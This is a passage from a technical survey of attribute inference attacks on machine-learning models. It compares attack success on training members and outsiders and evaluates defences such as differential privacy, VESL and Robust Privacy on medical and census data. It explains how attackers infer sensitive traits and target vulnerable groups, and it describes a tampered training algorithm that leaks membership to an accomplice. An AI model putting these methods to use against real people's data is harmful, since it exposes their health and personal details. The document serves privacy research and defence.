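A negative result means that the baseline does better than the attack, so by this standard the release causes the target no loss of privacy. In the hospital example, the choice of baseline changes the sign of the result. An attacker who names 100 of the 10,000 patients makes guesses for 1% of them, and with the settings above his PRC is 0.875 times his precision. The combined white-box attack with 50 outside records has a precision of 0.50. The loss is 0.29 against an imputer with the same 50 records and a precision of 0.24, but −0.23 against an imputer with 5,000 records and a precision of 0.62.

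Jayaraman and Evans would choose the baseline according to whether the underlying distribution is public. If it is, an attacker can make the same inferences by imputation, so releasing the model adds no risk. They built their dataset from discharge records that Texas publishes. Anyone can get 5,000 of these records, so the stronger baseline is the right one for that dataset. A hospital whose patients differ from those in any public dataset could not rely on that baseline.

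## Who is exposed: training members, outsiders and particular groups

An auditor can also compare how well the same attack works on training members and on outsiders, people from the same population whose records the developer left out of training. If the attack works better on the members, the model has revealed something about their particular records. If it works equally well on both groups, the attacker is using a pattern that holds for the population as a whole.

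### Attribute advantage

Yeom and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called attribute advantage. They imagine an experimenter who draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it, and then flips a coin. Depending on the coin, the target comes either from the training set or from the population. The attacker gets the model, the known part of the target record and the population's joint distribution, but does not see the coin. The measure is then

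attribute advantage = P(correct guess | training member) − P(correct guess | person from the population)

In Lantz's test on the warfarin patients, the attacker guessed the VKORC1 genotype correctly for 57.7% of the training patients and 55.0% of the others. The attribute advantage, which is the difference between these two rates, is only 0.027, although both rates are at least 19 percentage points higher than they would be if the attacker always guessed the most common genotype.

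An attacker can inflate this score by deliberately guessing wrong whenever he thinks the target is an outsider. Yeom and colleagues accept this flaw because an attacker who can do this can also recognise training members, which is itself a privacy loss.

They also consider replacing the second term with the success rate of the best possible guess without the model, but worry that this version would count general trends as leakage from the model. The guesser in their definition already knows the whole joint distribution, including how the sensitive attribute relates to the true label. No attacker can beat that guesser on outsiders, because a model built from other people's records can only add knowledge of the population, which the guesser already has. The alternative measure can therefore never be higher than attribute advantage. The worry does apply to weaker baselines such as the majority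 guess, because the attacker then gets credit for every pattern in the population.

### Overfitting and influence

A model overfits when it makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones. For a regression model, let σ_in be the standard deviation of its errors on training members and σ_out the standard deviation on outsiders. Yeom and colleagues analyse the Fredrikson attack in the simple case described earlier, with two equally common values whose predictions always differ by τ. The attribute advantage is

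½ [erf(τ / (2√2 σ_in)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σ_out))]

Here τ measures the influence of the sensitive attribute, meaning how far it moves the prediction. It is the regression counterpart of the influence that Wu and colleagues defined for yes-or-no outputs.

If the model's errors are twice as large on outsiders as on training members, the formula gives these results:

| Influence τ | Right about training members | Right about outsiders | Attribute advantage |
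|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 × σ_in | 69.1% | 59.9% | 0.09 |
| 3 × σ_in | 93.3% | 77.3% | 0.16 |
| 8 × σ_in | 100.0% | 97.7% | 0.02 |

When the attribute has no influence, the attacker learns nothing about anyone. As its influence grows, the advantage rises and then falls, because the attacker can also infer a very influential attribute for outsiders. In the last row, the attacker is right about almost everyone, so the advantage is close to zero.

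If the model does not overfit, σ_in equals σ_out and the advantage is zero at any level of influence. For a fixed τ, the advantage grows as the gap between the two error sizes widens. If the hidden attribute has two equally common values, the advantage can be at most ½. It reaches that maximum when the model fits its training members perfectly and its predictions for outsiders are useless.

In the idealised case that Wu and colleagues studied, the model never errs on anyone, so the attribute advantage is always zero. It is zero even for the even-or-odd model, where the attacker is right every time, so the measure can miss a great deal of exposure.

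Yeom and colleagues tested their theory on 4,819 of the consortium's warfarin patients, using linear regression models and decision trees that overfitted to different degrees. The attack had a clear advantage for both genes, and that advantage increased with overfitting. On film ratings from Netflix, with 17,769 yes-or-no inputs, no attack could effectively infer whether a user had watched a particular film. The researchers could not vary influence and overfitting separately in the Netflix data, so they did not observe the rise and fall that the formula predicts.

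A model that performs about as well on new records as on its training records can still leak information about its training members if someone has tampered with the training software. Yeom and colleagues wrote a training algorithm that teaches a model secret responses, which an accomplice with the right keys can use to recognise training members. On three image datasets, the algorithm reduced the model's accuracy by at most 4.7 percentage points, and in large enough networks the accomplice's membership advantage was at least 0.9. This attack infers membership rather than a hidden attribute, and it requires a dishonest supplier.

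### Inferring an attribute with a membership test

Membership advantage is the same kind of measure for membership inference. It is the share of training members the attacker correctly identifies, minus the share of people from the population he wrongly identifies as members. In the regression example, his best test is to call a record a training record if the model's error on it is less than 1.36 × σ_in. The error is below this threshold for 83% of training members and 50% of outsiders, so his membership advantage is 0.32.

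Yeom and colleagues use such a test to infer attributes. In the simplest version, the attacker picks one possible value at random, completes the target record with it and runs the test. If the record passes, he names that value, and otherwise he makes no guess. With m possible values, he picks the right one with probability 1/m, so

attribute advantage = membership advantage / m

With two values in the example, this is 0.16, the same as the Fredrikson attack's advantage in the third row of the table. The formulas imply that the Fredrikson attack can never have a higher advantage than this crude method when there are two equally common values and the errors are Gaussian. But the crude method identifies the correct value for only 41% of training members and 25% of outsiders, while the Fredrikson attack does so for about 93% and 77%. Two attacks can therefore have the same attribute advantage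 even if one reveals far more.

Jayaraman and Evans later compared a better version, which tests every value, with imputation. On the warfarin data, this version had a higher attribute advantage than the Fredrikson attack for both genes.

An attribute inference attack can also be used to infer membership. Someone who has a person's complete record can hide one attribute, run the attack, and call the person a training member if the guess is correct. Yeom and colleagues prove that the membership advantage of this method equals the attribute advantage of the attack. A model that gives an attacker attribute advantage must therefore also reveal membership.

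### Classifiers that reveal membership but not attributes

Zhao, Asghar and colleagues (2019), in *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*, examined the idea that a membership test might be enough to build an attribute inference attack. The follow-up, *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, finds that it usually isn't enough when the model is a classifier.

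In an ordinary membership test, the attacker has to tell training members from other people, who usually differ from them in many ways. To infer an attribute, he has to tell a training member's real record from a copy with one answer changed. The 2021 paper calls this harder task strong membership inference. It proves two things about it:

- An attacker can succeed at ordinary membership inference and have no success at all at the strong kind. The proof constructs a classifier whose output stays the same in the immediate surroundings of every training record.
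- Anyone with an attribute advantage can achieve about the same advantage at strong membership inference. If strong membership inference is impossible, so is attribute inference in this sense.

The second proof assumes that the altered copy is about as plausible as the real record. This is reasonable for a list of purchases with one item removed, but less so for the record of a patient who takes insulin but does not have diabetes, because an attacker could rule out that record without the model.

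Researchers tested five membership attacks on classifiers trained on check-in locations, shopping records and images. On the location data, which has 467 yes-or-no attributes, one attack had an AUC of 0.7 for distinguishing training records from copies with ten attributes changed. With one to three attributes changed, the AUC was close to 0.5, the level of chance. Training the attacks on near-copies did not solve the problem. Results were similar for logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests.

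They then turned three of these attacks into attribute inference attacks. For the location and shopping data, they hid the 15 most informative attributes of each target, which leaves 32,768 candidate records. Across all the datasets, the attribute advantage never exceeded 0.007. Getting all 15 attributes right is extremely hard, but the results were only slightly better when the researchers hid just one, as is normal in the Fredrikson attack.

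The attacker did better when success required getting only eight or more of the 15 attributes right. His advantage then reached 0.16 on the location data, and it tended to be higher for models that overfitted more. This is a low standard, since random guessing meets it half the time, and the attacker does not know which of his guesses are correct.

These results differ from those of Yeom and colleagues on the warfarin data, where the attack had a clear advantage. The 2021 paper explains the difference by the type of true label. The attacker can measure how far the prediction for each candidate value is from the true dose, which is a number, but has much less to compare when the label is a category. The number of attributes could be another reason. The warfarin model has about eight, so each can matter a good deal, while the location and shopping models have hundreds.

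The finding does not cover every classifier either. Fredrikson and colleagues' attacks on survey decision trees were much more precise for people in the training half. Those trees were trained on small or unbalanced surveys, and the white-box attacker could also read the path counts.

### Equal success on outsiders

Mehnaz and colleagues set aside 10,000 people from the Adult census data and 5,079 from the marriage survey before training their models. CSMIA and LOMIA worked equally well on these outsiders and on the training members. With samples of this size, the accuracy comparison on the Adult data could miss a difference of up to about one percentage point, but not a large one.

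Both attacks therefore have an attribute advantage close to zero, although they beat the majority guess by about 18 percentage points on the Adult tree. They mainly exploit the link between income and marriage, which holds just as well for people who never gave the developer their data.

A developer could call this model safe if they reported only the attribute advantage, or dangerous if they reported only the improvement over the majority guess, even though both measures describe the same guesses.

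### Whether a population pattern can breach privacy

Researchers disagree about whether such guesses are a privacy problem. Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that learning a pattern in a population is a privacy risk if it makes inferences about individuals more accurate. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in 2016 that learning such a pattern is science and not a breach.

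One argument for McSherry's position is that the model would be the same if the outsider had never existed, so it cannot have leaked anything the outsider disclosed. Another is that treating every such inference as a breach would rule out a good deal of useful research. For example, the link between VKORC1 and warfarin dose helps doctors prescribe safely, but it also lets someone who knows a patient's dose make a better guess about the patient's version of the gene.

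Three points support Cormode's view. A patient whose insurer has inferred their genetic marker suffers the same harm whether or not their record was in the training data. People outside the training data also had even less say than training members, who might at least have refused to take part. And a pattern in the population is not necessarily public. If only the developer had enough data to discover it, releasing the model made it available to the attacker.

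Yeom and colleagues use definitions that follow the first view, attributing inferences from general trends to patterns that already existed, not to the model. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* uses a similar definition but concedes that correlations can be a privacy issue when the attacker does not know the distribution. Mehnaz and colleagues take the second view and describe their results on outsiders as a breach of "distributional privacy".

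Part of this dispute is about terminology, and an auditor can avoid it by reporting three figures: the attack's accuracy on training members, its accuracy on outsiders, and the accuracy of the best guess an attacker could realistically make without the model. The gap between the first two measures the risk training members took by contributing their data, and the gap between the last two measures how much releasing the model exposed everyone else.

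The disagreement still matters when a developer chooses a remedy. Deleting a person's record, or using differential privacy to limit its effect on the model, can reduce the first gap. Neither is meant to remove a pattern that thousands of other records support, so a person cannot avoid inferences based on such a pattern by withholding data.

### Women, men and a missing baseline

An attack's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. When Mehnaz and colleagues ran LOMIA against a neural network trained on the Adult data, it inferred marital status correctly for 85.9% of the 11,486 women and 62.4% of the 23,736 men. Among racial groups, it was most accurate for Black people, at 78.2%. They found similar differences in accuracy between religious groups in the marriage survey and between occupations in the Adult data.

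They tested two possible causes. LOMIA learns from records to which it has assigned a marital status, so it might have had more correct examples for women, but the share of records with a correctly assigned value was about 21% for both sexes. The neural network also predicted income more accurately for women (92.4%) than for men (81.4%), which fits the pattern, but this relationship was not consistent across racial groups.

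Marital status may simply be easier to guess for women in this dataset, with or without the model. Suppose one woman in six is married. Since 16,893 of the 35,222 people are married, 63% of the men would then be married. An attacker who guesses "single" for every woman and "married" for every man would be right about 83% of the women and 63% of the men, which is almost the same as LOMIA's accuracy. To show that the model exposes women more than men, an auditor would have to compare the attack's accuracy for each group with the accuracy of always guessing that group's most common status.

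High accuracy in a group also does not mean that everyone in it is equally exposed. LOMIA's results for the Adult decision tree, broken down by income, show who escapes:

| Group | People | Correctly inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Married, high income | 7,565 | 7,548 (99.8%) |
| Single, low income | 17,121 | 17,085 (99.8%) |
| Single, high income | 1,208 | 47 (3.9%) |
| Married, low income | 9,328 | 26 (0.3%) |

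The attack almost certainly exposes people who fit the usual pattern and gets the attribute wrong for those who don't. For some attributes, being misjudged may be worse than being exposed. People can also suffer when an attacker wrongly believes they have a disease or a criminal record.

### Ranking groups by angular difference

An attacker who does not need to guess for everyone can target the groups where he is most likely to be right. He can find these groups using what Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) call angular difference, the angle they measured between the lines for high and low earners.

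The measure works because of how the model's confidence responds to the sensitive attribute. If marital status makes no difference, the model is equally confident with "married" and with "single" filled in, so every point lies on the diagonal and the two lines coincide. If the model associates marriage with high income, high earners get more confident predictions as "married" and low earners as "single", and the two lines separate. With more than two labels, the attacker averages the angles between all pairs of lines:

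angular difference = (sum of the angles between all pairs of lines) / (number of pairs)

Kabir and colleagues extended the measure to single records in 2026 by using artificial neighbours. Selecting the quarter of records with the widest angles raised accuracy from about 70% to 83% on the Adult data, but by much less on the 2019 census data:

| Attack on the 2019 census data | All records | Quarter with the widest angles |
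|---|---|---|
| CSMIA | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| LOMIA | 69.8% | 74.0% |

Kabir and colleagues suspect that the artificial neighbours were less realistic there. An attacker could not easily tell in advance which case applied, because they would have no known answers to check against.

### Exposure and similar records

Someone who holds the training data can estimate the risk more directly. Kabir and colleagues propose that a record is vulnerable if many similar records have the same sensitive value. They define a record's neighbours as the training records that have the same true label and lie within a certain distance. Each category that differs adds 1 to the distance, and a difference in a number counts in standard deviations. They set the limit at 5. Then

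neighbourhood similarity = neighbours with the same sensitive value / all neighbours

The tool AttriVET identifies vulnerable records without using the model or running an attack. It labels a record vulnerable if the share of its neighbours with the same sensitive value is higher than the marginal prior of that value. For example, if 48% of all people are married, it labels a married person vulnerable when more than 48% of that person's neighbours are married.

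Kabir and colleagues checked its labels against the real results of attacks on neural networks. The table shows how often the tool correctly predicted whether an attack would succeed on a record:

| Dataset | CSMIA | LOMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 census | 87.9% | 98.5% |
| Adult | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Texas hospitals | 94.3% | 99.3% |

One experiment tested whether neighbours cause the risk. The researchers picked 100 people at random from the census data, changed each person's neighbourhood to contain equal numbers of married and single people, and trained a new model on each altered dataset. CSMIA was right about 51 of the 100 people and LOMIA about 49, which is what coin tosses would give. At their usual accuracy, the attacks would have been right about 66 and 70 people, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large drop.

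Both results are good evidence that exposure depends on patterns in the data, though the patterns may be less local than the word "neighbourhood" suggests. The census and hospital tests used training sets of 50,000 people, built so that exactly 35,000 (70%) have the sensitive value that is more common for their label. AttriVET classed 35,023 people as vulnerable in the census data and exactly 35,000 in the hospital data. On the Adult data, it classed 24,853 as vulnerable, and the simple income rule is correct for 24,686.

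The tool therefore seems to identify mainly the people who fit the overall relationship between label and attribute. LOMIA learns to use the same relationship, which would explain why the tool predicts its results almost perfectly. The experiment with 100 people has a similar weakness. A distance of 5 is large for records with about a dozen attributes, so balancing a neighbourhood may have changed a substantial part of the training set and weakened the relationship between marriage and income for everyone.

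### People whose neighbours do not give them away

The type of model seems to affect which records are vulnerable more than Kabir and colleagues conclude. They call its effect limited, but in their own results on the census data, AttriVET's predictions were right for 97.6% of records when CSMIA attacked an XGBoost model and only 77.6% when it attacked a random forest, even though both methods combine decision trees.

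AttriVET classed the same 35,023 people as vulnerable, since it does not use the model. The published precision and recall imply that CSMIA correctly inferred marital status for nearly 96% of them, but also for roughly 9,700 of the 15,000 people AttriVET had classed as safe. In total, CSMIA was correct for about 86% of the training members, compared with 66% for the neural network. Classing everyone as vulnerable would have predicted CSMIA's results more accurately than AttriVET did.

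The random forest had probably memorised many of its training records, so it could give a higher confidence score when the attacker filled in a person's real marital status, even if most similar people had the other status. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* also found that random forests overfitted more than the other models it tested, although its attacks still failed to separate training records from very close copies. LOMIA, which does not use confidence scores, was right about only 71% of people when used on the census forest, so the extra information must have come largely from the scores.

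Running CSMIA on outsiders would test this explanation. If the forest had memorised its training members, accuracy should fall well below 86% for outsiders, and the attribute advantage would be large. AttriVET cannot detect this kind of exposure, which depends on how closely the model fits each person's own record, not on how many similar people share the sensitive value.

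## Defences and what they cost

The easiest way to hinder the Fredrikson attack is to publish less about the model. Without the marginal priors or the confusion matrix, the attacker has to estimate both factors in his score. Without path counts, he cannot run the white-box attack on decision trees. CSMIA and LOMIA use none of these figures, so withholding them does not hinder either attack. It also deprives honest users of the error rates and path counts they need to judge how far to trust a prediction.

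A query limit would hinder LOMIA, which needed 70,444 queries to cover the Adult training data, but it would not stop someone from using CSMIA on one person, which takes only two queries.

### Rounding the confidence scores

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding in 2015, but only against face reconstruction. That attack uses tiny changes in confidence to work out how to adjust the image. When they rounded the scores of their simplest face model to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

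Attribute inference can work with much coarser differences. In the earlier example, CSMIA compares a confidence of 70% for "yes" with 60% for "no", and rounding to the nearest 0.05 leaves both numbers unchanged. Rounding hides the answer only when the two scores are close together. If just one candidate value produces the true label, CSMIA doesn't use the scores.

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists rounding the scores and adding noise to them among the proposed defences. Kabir and colleagues point out that LOMIA shows the limits of altering scores, because it uses only the predicted labels.

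### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

If a model does not take marital status as an input, the attacker cannot query it with "married" and then "single". The Fredrikson attack is reduced to guessing the most common value, and CSMIA and LOMIA have no outputs to compare. Kabir and colleagues trained models without the sensitive attribute and found that the models' accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on the 2019 census data, 2.5 on the Adult data and 3.9 on the Texas hospital data.

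However, related attributes stay in the model. If a model trained on the original Adult data kept the column for "husband" and "wife", an attacker who does not know a person's entry in that column could try its possible values instead, and the best-fitting one would reveal marital status. The neuron attack by Jayaraman and Evans would probably also work, since its signal comes from the other attributes.

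Some models, such as those for warfarin dosing, would be much less useful without the attribute. According to research that Fredrikson and colleagues cite, the two warfarin genes, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in the dose patients need.

### Moving the attribute within a decision tree

Fredrikson and colleagues also tried keeping the sensitive attribute but controlling where a decision tree uses it. They changed the training algorithm so that it could split on the question about cheating only at one chosen level of the tree. They then drew 100 random samples, each containing 90% of the steak survey, and trained a tree on each sample for each of 12 levels.

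The white-box attack did worst when the question was near the top or the bottom of the tree. With the question at the very top, the attack's accuracy was only 1% above the majority guess, and the trees predicted steak preferences best. When the question was near the bottom, the algorithm left it out of many branches, so the attack could do no better than the majority guess for people on those branches. The researchers do not explain why the attack did poorly at the top.

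This evidence is encouraging but thin. Without the defence, the attack on the BigML tree was only 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the majority guess, so the defence had little advantage to remove. A gain of one percentage point among 332 people is still about three people, and accuracy does not show whether the attacker could identify them with confidence. The trees were also poor models that predicted steak preferences correctly less than 40% of the time.

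The test did not include CSMIA or LOMIA, which had not yet appeared. Both attacks exploit the effect that a question at the top of a tree can have on everybody's prediction.

### Differential privacy and the warfarin models

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a training algorithm produces. The algorithm K must be random, usually because it adds noise. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one row, and any set S of possible results,

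P(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) ∈ S)

A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection. At ε = 0.25, one record can make a result at most 1.28 times as likely. This limit rises to 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5.

In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues tested two private methods on the warfarin data. The first, the functional mechanism, fits a linear regression by adding random noise to the formula for the total squared error, then choosing the coefficients that minimise the noisy formula. The second produces an artificial dataset from noisy counts of how often each combination of values occurs, and anyone can then train a model on it. They generated 100 private models for each method at each of five privacy budgets from 0.25 to 100, and attacked them all.

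With private regression and a budget ε of 1 or less, the attack largely failed. At ε = 1 it guessed VKORC1 only about 5 points better than the majority guess, compared with 22 points for the ordinary model, and it was no more accurate for training patients than for others. At ε = 5 the training patients were again measurably easier to attack. By ε = 20 the attack did nearly as well as on an unprotected model.

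The artificial datasets revealed more about VKORC1 than private regression did at every privacy budget. An attacker who counted genotypes among similar patients directly reached up to 63% accuracy, compared with 55% to 60% with private regression. Two methods with the same ε can therefore expose patients to different degrees. The result is also a reason for caution about synthetic training data, which *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists among the proposed defences.

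### What the noise did to simulated patients

A less accurate dosing model can injure people, because too little warfarin fails to prevent strokes and too much causes bleeding. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore simulated a clinical trial with patients drawn from the 853 in the validation group. Each patient started treatment in three ways: on a fixed 10 mg a day, on a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and on a dose from a private one.

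A physiological model then predicted each patient's clotting time over 90 days, while simulated doctors adjusted the dose at regular visits. The researchers used published figures to convert these clotting times into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

At budgets of 5 or less, private regression significantly raised all three risks, to as much as 1.26 times the risk under fixed dosing. If 1% of patients on the fixed dose died, for example, the rate would rise to at most 1.26%. The artificial datasets also raised the risks, though the increase in bleeding was not significant at budgets above 1. At budgets of 20 or more, both methods reduced the risk of stroke and death below that of fixed dosing, but at those budgets they gave the genes little protection.

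No budget in the study both kept patients' genes private and improved their treatment. Fixed dosing reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so a hospital that chose a budget of 1 would have done better to use fixed dosing instead of the model. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that restricting access to the model may be best when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly.

### A more accurate private model

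The medical harm came from both differential privacy itself and the particular methods used to achieve it. In 2015 Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues replied with *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, which uses a simpler method, output perturbation. The developer trains a regression so that no single record can move the coefficients far, then adds noise to the finished coefficients. A small amount of noise is enough because each record has so little effect. On the same warfarin data, this gave accurate models even at ε = 0.1.

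The improved models were also more susceptible to the attack, which helps explain the 2014 result. The attack had failed at small budgets largely because the noise had damaged the relationship between genes and dose, and the same damage made the model dangerous to patients. If a private model preserves that relationship, both doctors and attackers can use it.

### What differential privacy leaves open

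Differential privacy compares a model trained with a person's record to one trained without it. Suppose an attacker would guess a patient's genotype correctly 55% of the time from a model trained without that patient, and so be wrong 45% of the time. Adding the record can reduce his chance of being wrong by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1, he is still wrong at least 41% of the time and right at most 59%. He could be right up to 83% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.7% at ε = 5.

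The guarantee does not limit the 55%, which comes from the pattern in other patients' records. Even a small budget therefore won't necessarily reduce the attacker's accuracy to that of always guessing the most common value.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, still recommends differential privacy against attribute inference, and regularisation to prevent overfitting. Both make sense when a model has memorised its training records, as the random forest in the previous section probably had. They give much less protection against CSMIA and LOMIA on the Adult models, where the attacks worked equally well on people whose records were not in the training data.

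### Penalising information about the input

Wang, Zhang and Jia take a different approach in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020). They try to reduce how much the model's prediction reveals about its input, whoever the input describes. During training, the developer minimises

classification loss + β × I(X; Ŷ)

Here X is the input, Ŷ is the prediction and β sets the strength of the penalty. I(X; Ŷ) is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other:

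I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X)

H is the entropy defined earlier. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the second term is zero. If such a model returns two labels equally often, the penalty is 1 bit. If it returns one of them 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.47 bits. The penalty reaches zero only when everybody gets the same label, so it conflicts with the purpose of the model.

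Wang and colleagues derived practical approximations for linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, and reported a better balance of privacy and accuracy than earlier defences. To defend against attribute inference, a developer can penalise only what a neural network's internal representation reveals about the sensitive attribute. Privacy and accuracy still conflict if that attribute helps to predict the label.

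Kabir and colleagues tested a modified version that applies the penalty only to records their tool AttriVET classes as vulnerable. It held both attacks to about 50%, the level of random guessing, but it also made the models useless. Accuracy on the census and Texas data fell from about 80% to 50%, which is chance level because each label is equally common. On the Adult data it fell from 84.5% to 75.7%, about what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone, since 75% of the people in that training set have low incomes. These results do not show how the original version would have performed.

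### VESL: balancing the training data

In 2026 Kabir and colleagues proposed their own defence, VESL, which rests on their finding that a record is vulnerable when many similar records share its sensitive value. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. He uses AttriVET to divide the training records into vulnerable and non-vulnerable ones.
2. For each sensitive value, he repeats records from the smaller group until both groups are the same size, and spreads them over five subsets.
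3. He trains a small model on each subset and averages the five models' parameters into one.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until he has five averaged models.

The finished system answers each query either by majority vote among the five or by choosing one of them at random.

AttriVET mainly picks out people who fit the overall link between marital status and income, so equalising the two groups in the census data makes high and low incomes about equally common among married and single people. VESL therefore seems to work mainly by removing that link from the training data.

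The next table shows how often the attacks were right. The imputation figures are for the "practical" kind.

| Attack and defence | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSMIA, no defence | 66.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| CSMIA, VESL with majority vote | 37.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| CSMIA, VESL with random choice | 46.1% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| LOMIA, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| LOMIA, VESL with majority vote | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
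| LOMIA, VESL with random choice | 36.3% | 62.9% | 52.4% |
| Imputation, without the model | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that a model trained with VESL reveals no more than imputation would. The attacks are less accurate than imputation on every dataset, though LOMIA is only half a percentage point below it on the Adult data. But LOMIA has a higher F1 score than imputation on that dataset, 65.0% compared with 62.0%.

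The census results are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker who is right 35.1% of the time about an attribute with two possible values can reverse every guess and be right 64.9% of the time. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge this and note that 64.9% is still below the accuracy of imputation, but the margin is less than a percentage point. The model still contains a strong signal about the attribute, but in the opposite direction from the one the attack assumes. Balancing may have overcorrected, because age and working hours still carry part of the link between marriage and income, and the model may have learned to offset it.

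An attacker would need some reason to reverse his guesses, such as knowing that high earners are usually married. But then he could apply that rule directly and be right about 70% of the people in this dataset, which no change to the model can prevent.

VESL also protects less against targeted attacks than Kabir and colleagues suggest when they say that the attacker can no longer pick out easier targets. Among the quarter of Adult records with the widest angles, VESL reduced accuracy from about 83% to 74.3% for CSMIA and 74.9% for LOMIA. These rates are still 12 and 9 points above the attacks' overall accuracy under VESL, not far from the 13-point advantage without it.

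### The price of VESL

| Model | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Sensitive attribute left out | 78.5% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| VESL with majority vote | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| VESL with random choice | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.1% |

With majority voting, VESL lowers accuracy on new records by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points. Leaving the attribute out lowers accuracy less on all three datasets, and it gives CSMIA and LOMIA nothing to vary. Kabir and colleagues reply that removing a sensitive attribute is not always feasible and that a VESL model still learns from it. But VESL does not suit a developer who wants to keep the attribute for accuracy, because on these datasets its models are less accurate than models trained without the attribute.

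Fairness may be a better reason to use VESL. With majority voting on the census data, the gap between married and single people's rates of predicted high income fell from 48 to 21 percentage points. However, fairness constraints alone do not reliably protect privacy. Kabir and colleagues report that Dibbo and colleagues tried them as a defence and found them ineffective.

### Robust Privacy: hiding small differences between inputs

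*Robust Privacy*, the 2026 proposal by Jin and colleagues, changes how the model answers queries but not how it is trained. It protects the person whose details are in the query. For each query, the service makes 1,000 or 5,000 copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label the model gives most often.

Averaging over noisy copies makes the answer stable, and the service can calculate a distance within which it will not change:

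R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's probability, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, R is 1.28σ. All inputs closer than R get the same label, so someone who sees only that label cannot tell them apart. The guarantee can fail because the service estimates the probabilities from a sample, and Jin and colleagues set that risk at 1%.

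They tested the method on 100,000 medical insurance records, with a model that predicts whether a patient is high-risk. The attacker knows everything except the patient's age, sees a "high-risk" label, and searches for the youngest age that would still produce it. These are the results with 5,000 copies per query:

| Noise (σ) | Median range of possible ages | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 years | 100% |
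| 0.1 | 23.4 years | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

At the highest noise level, the attacker's range widened by 6.5 years, while the model went from making no mistakes to answering about one query in six wrongly or not at all. The search stopped at age 60, so the figures understate how much the range grew. Using 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 improved both privacy and accuracy, but each query takes five times as much computation.

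Jin and colleagues also compared Robust Privacy with differentially private training as a defence against face reconstruction. Robust Privacy held the attack's success rate to 21% with 98.4% accuracy, while differentially private training gave similar protection only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. Because this comparison used a different attack, it does not show which method better protects a hidden attribute.

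The guarantee suits a continuous attribute such as age, where nearby values can share a label. For a yes-or-no attribute, it helps only if R is larger than the distance between the two codes. The age test gave the attacker the model's prediction but not the true label, so it does not show how well the method would work against the Fredrikson attack, CSMIA or LOMIA. If the averaged model still gives different labels for "married" and "single", an attacker who knows someone's real income can still compare those labels with it.
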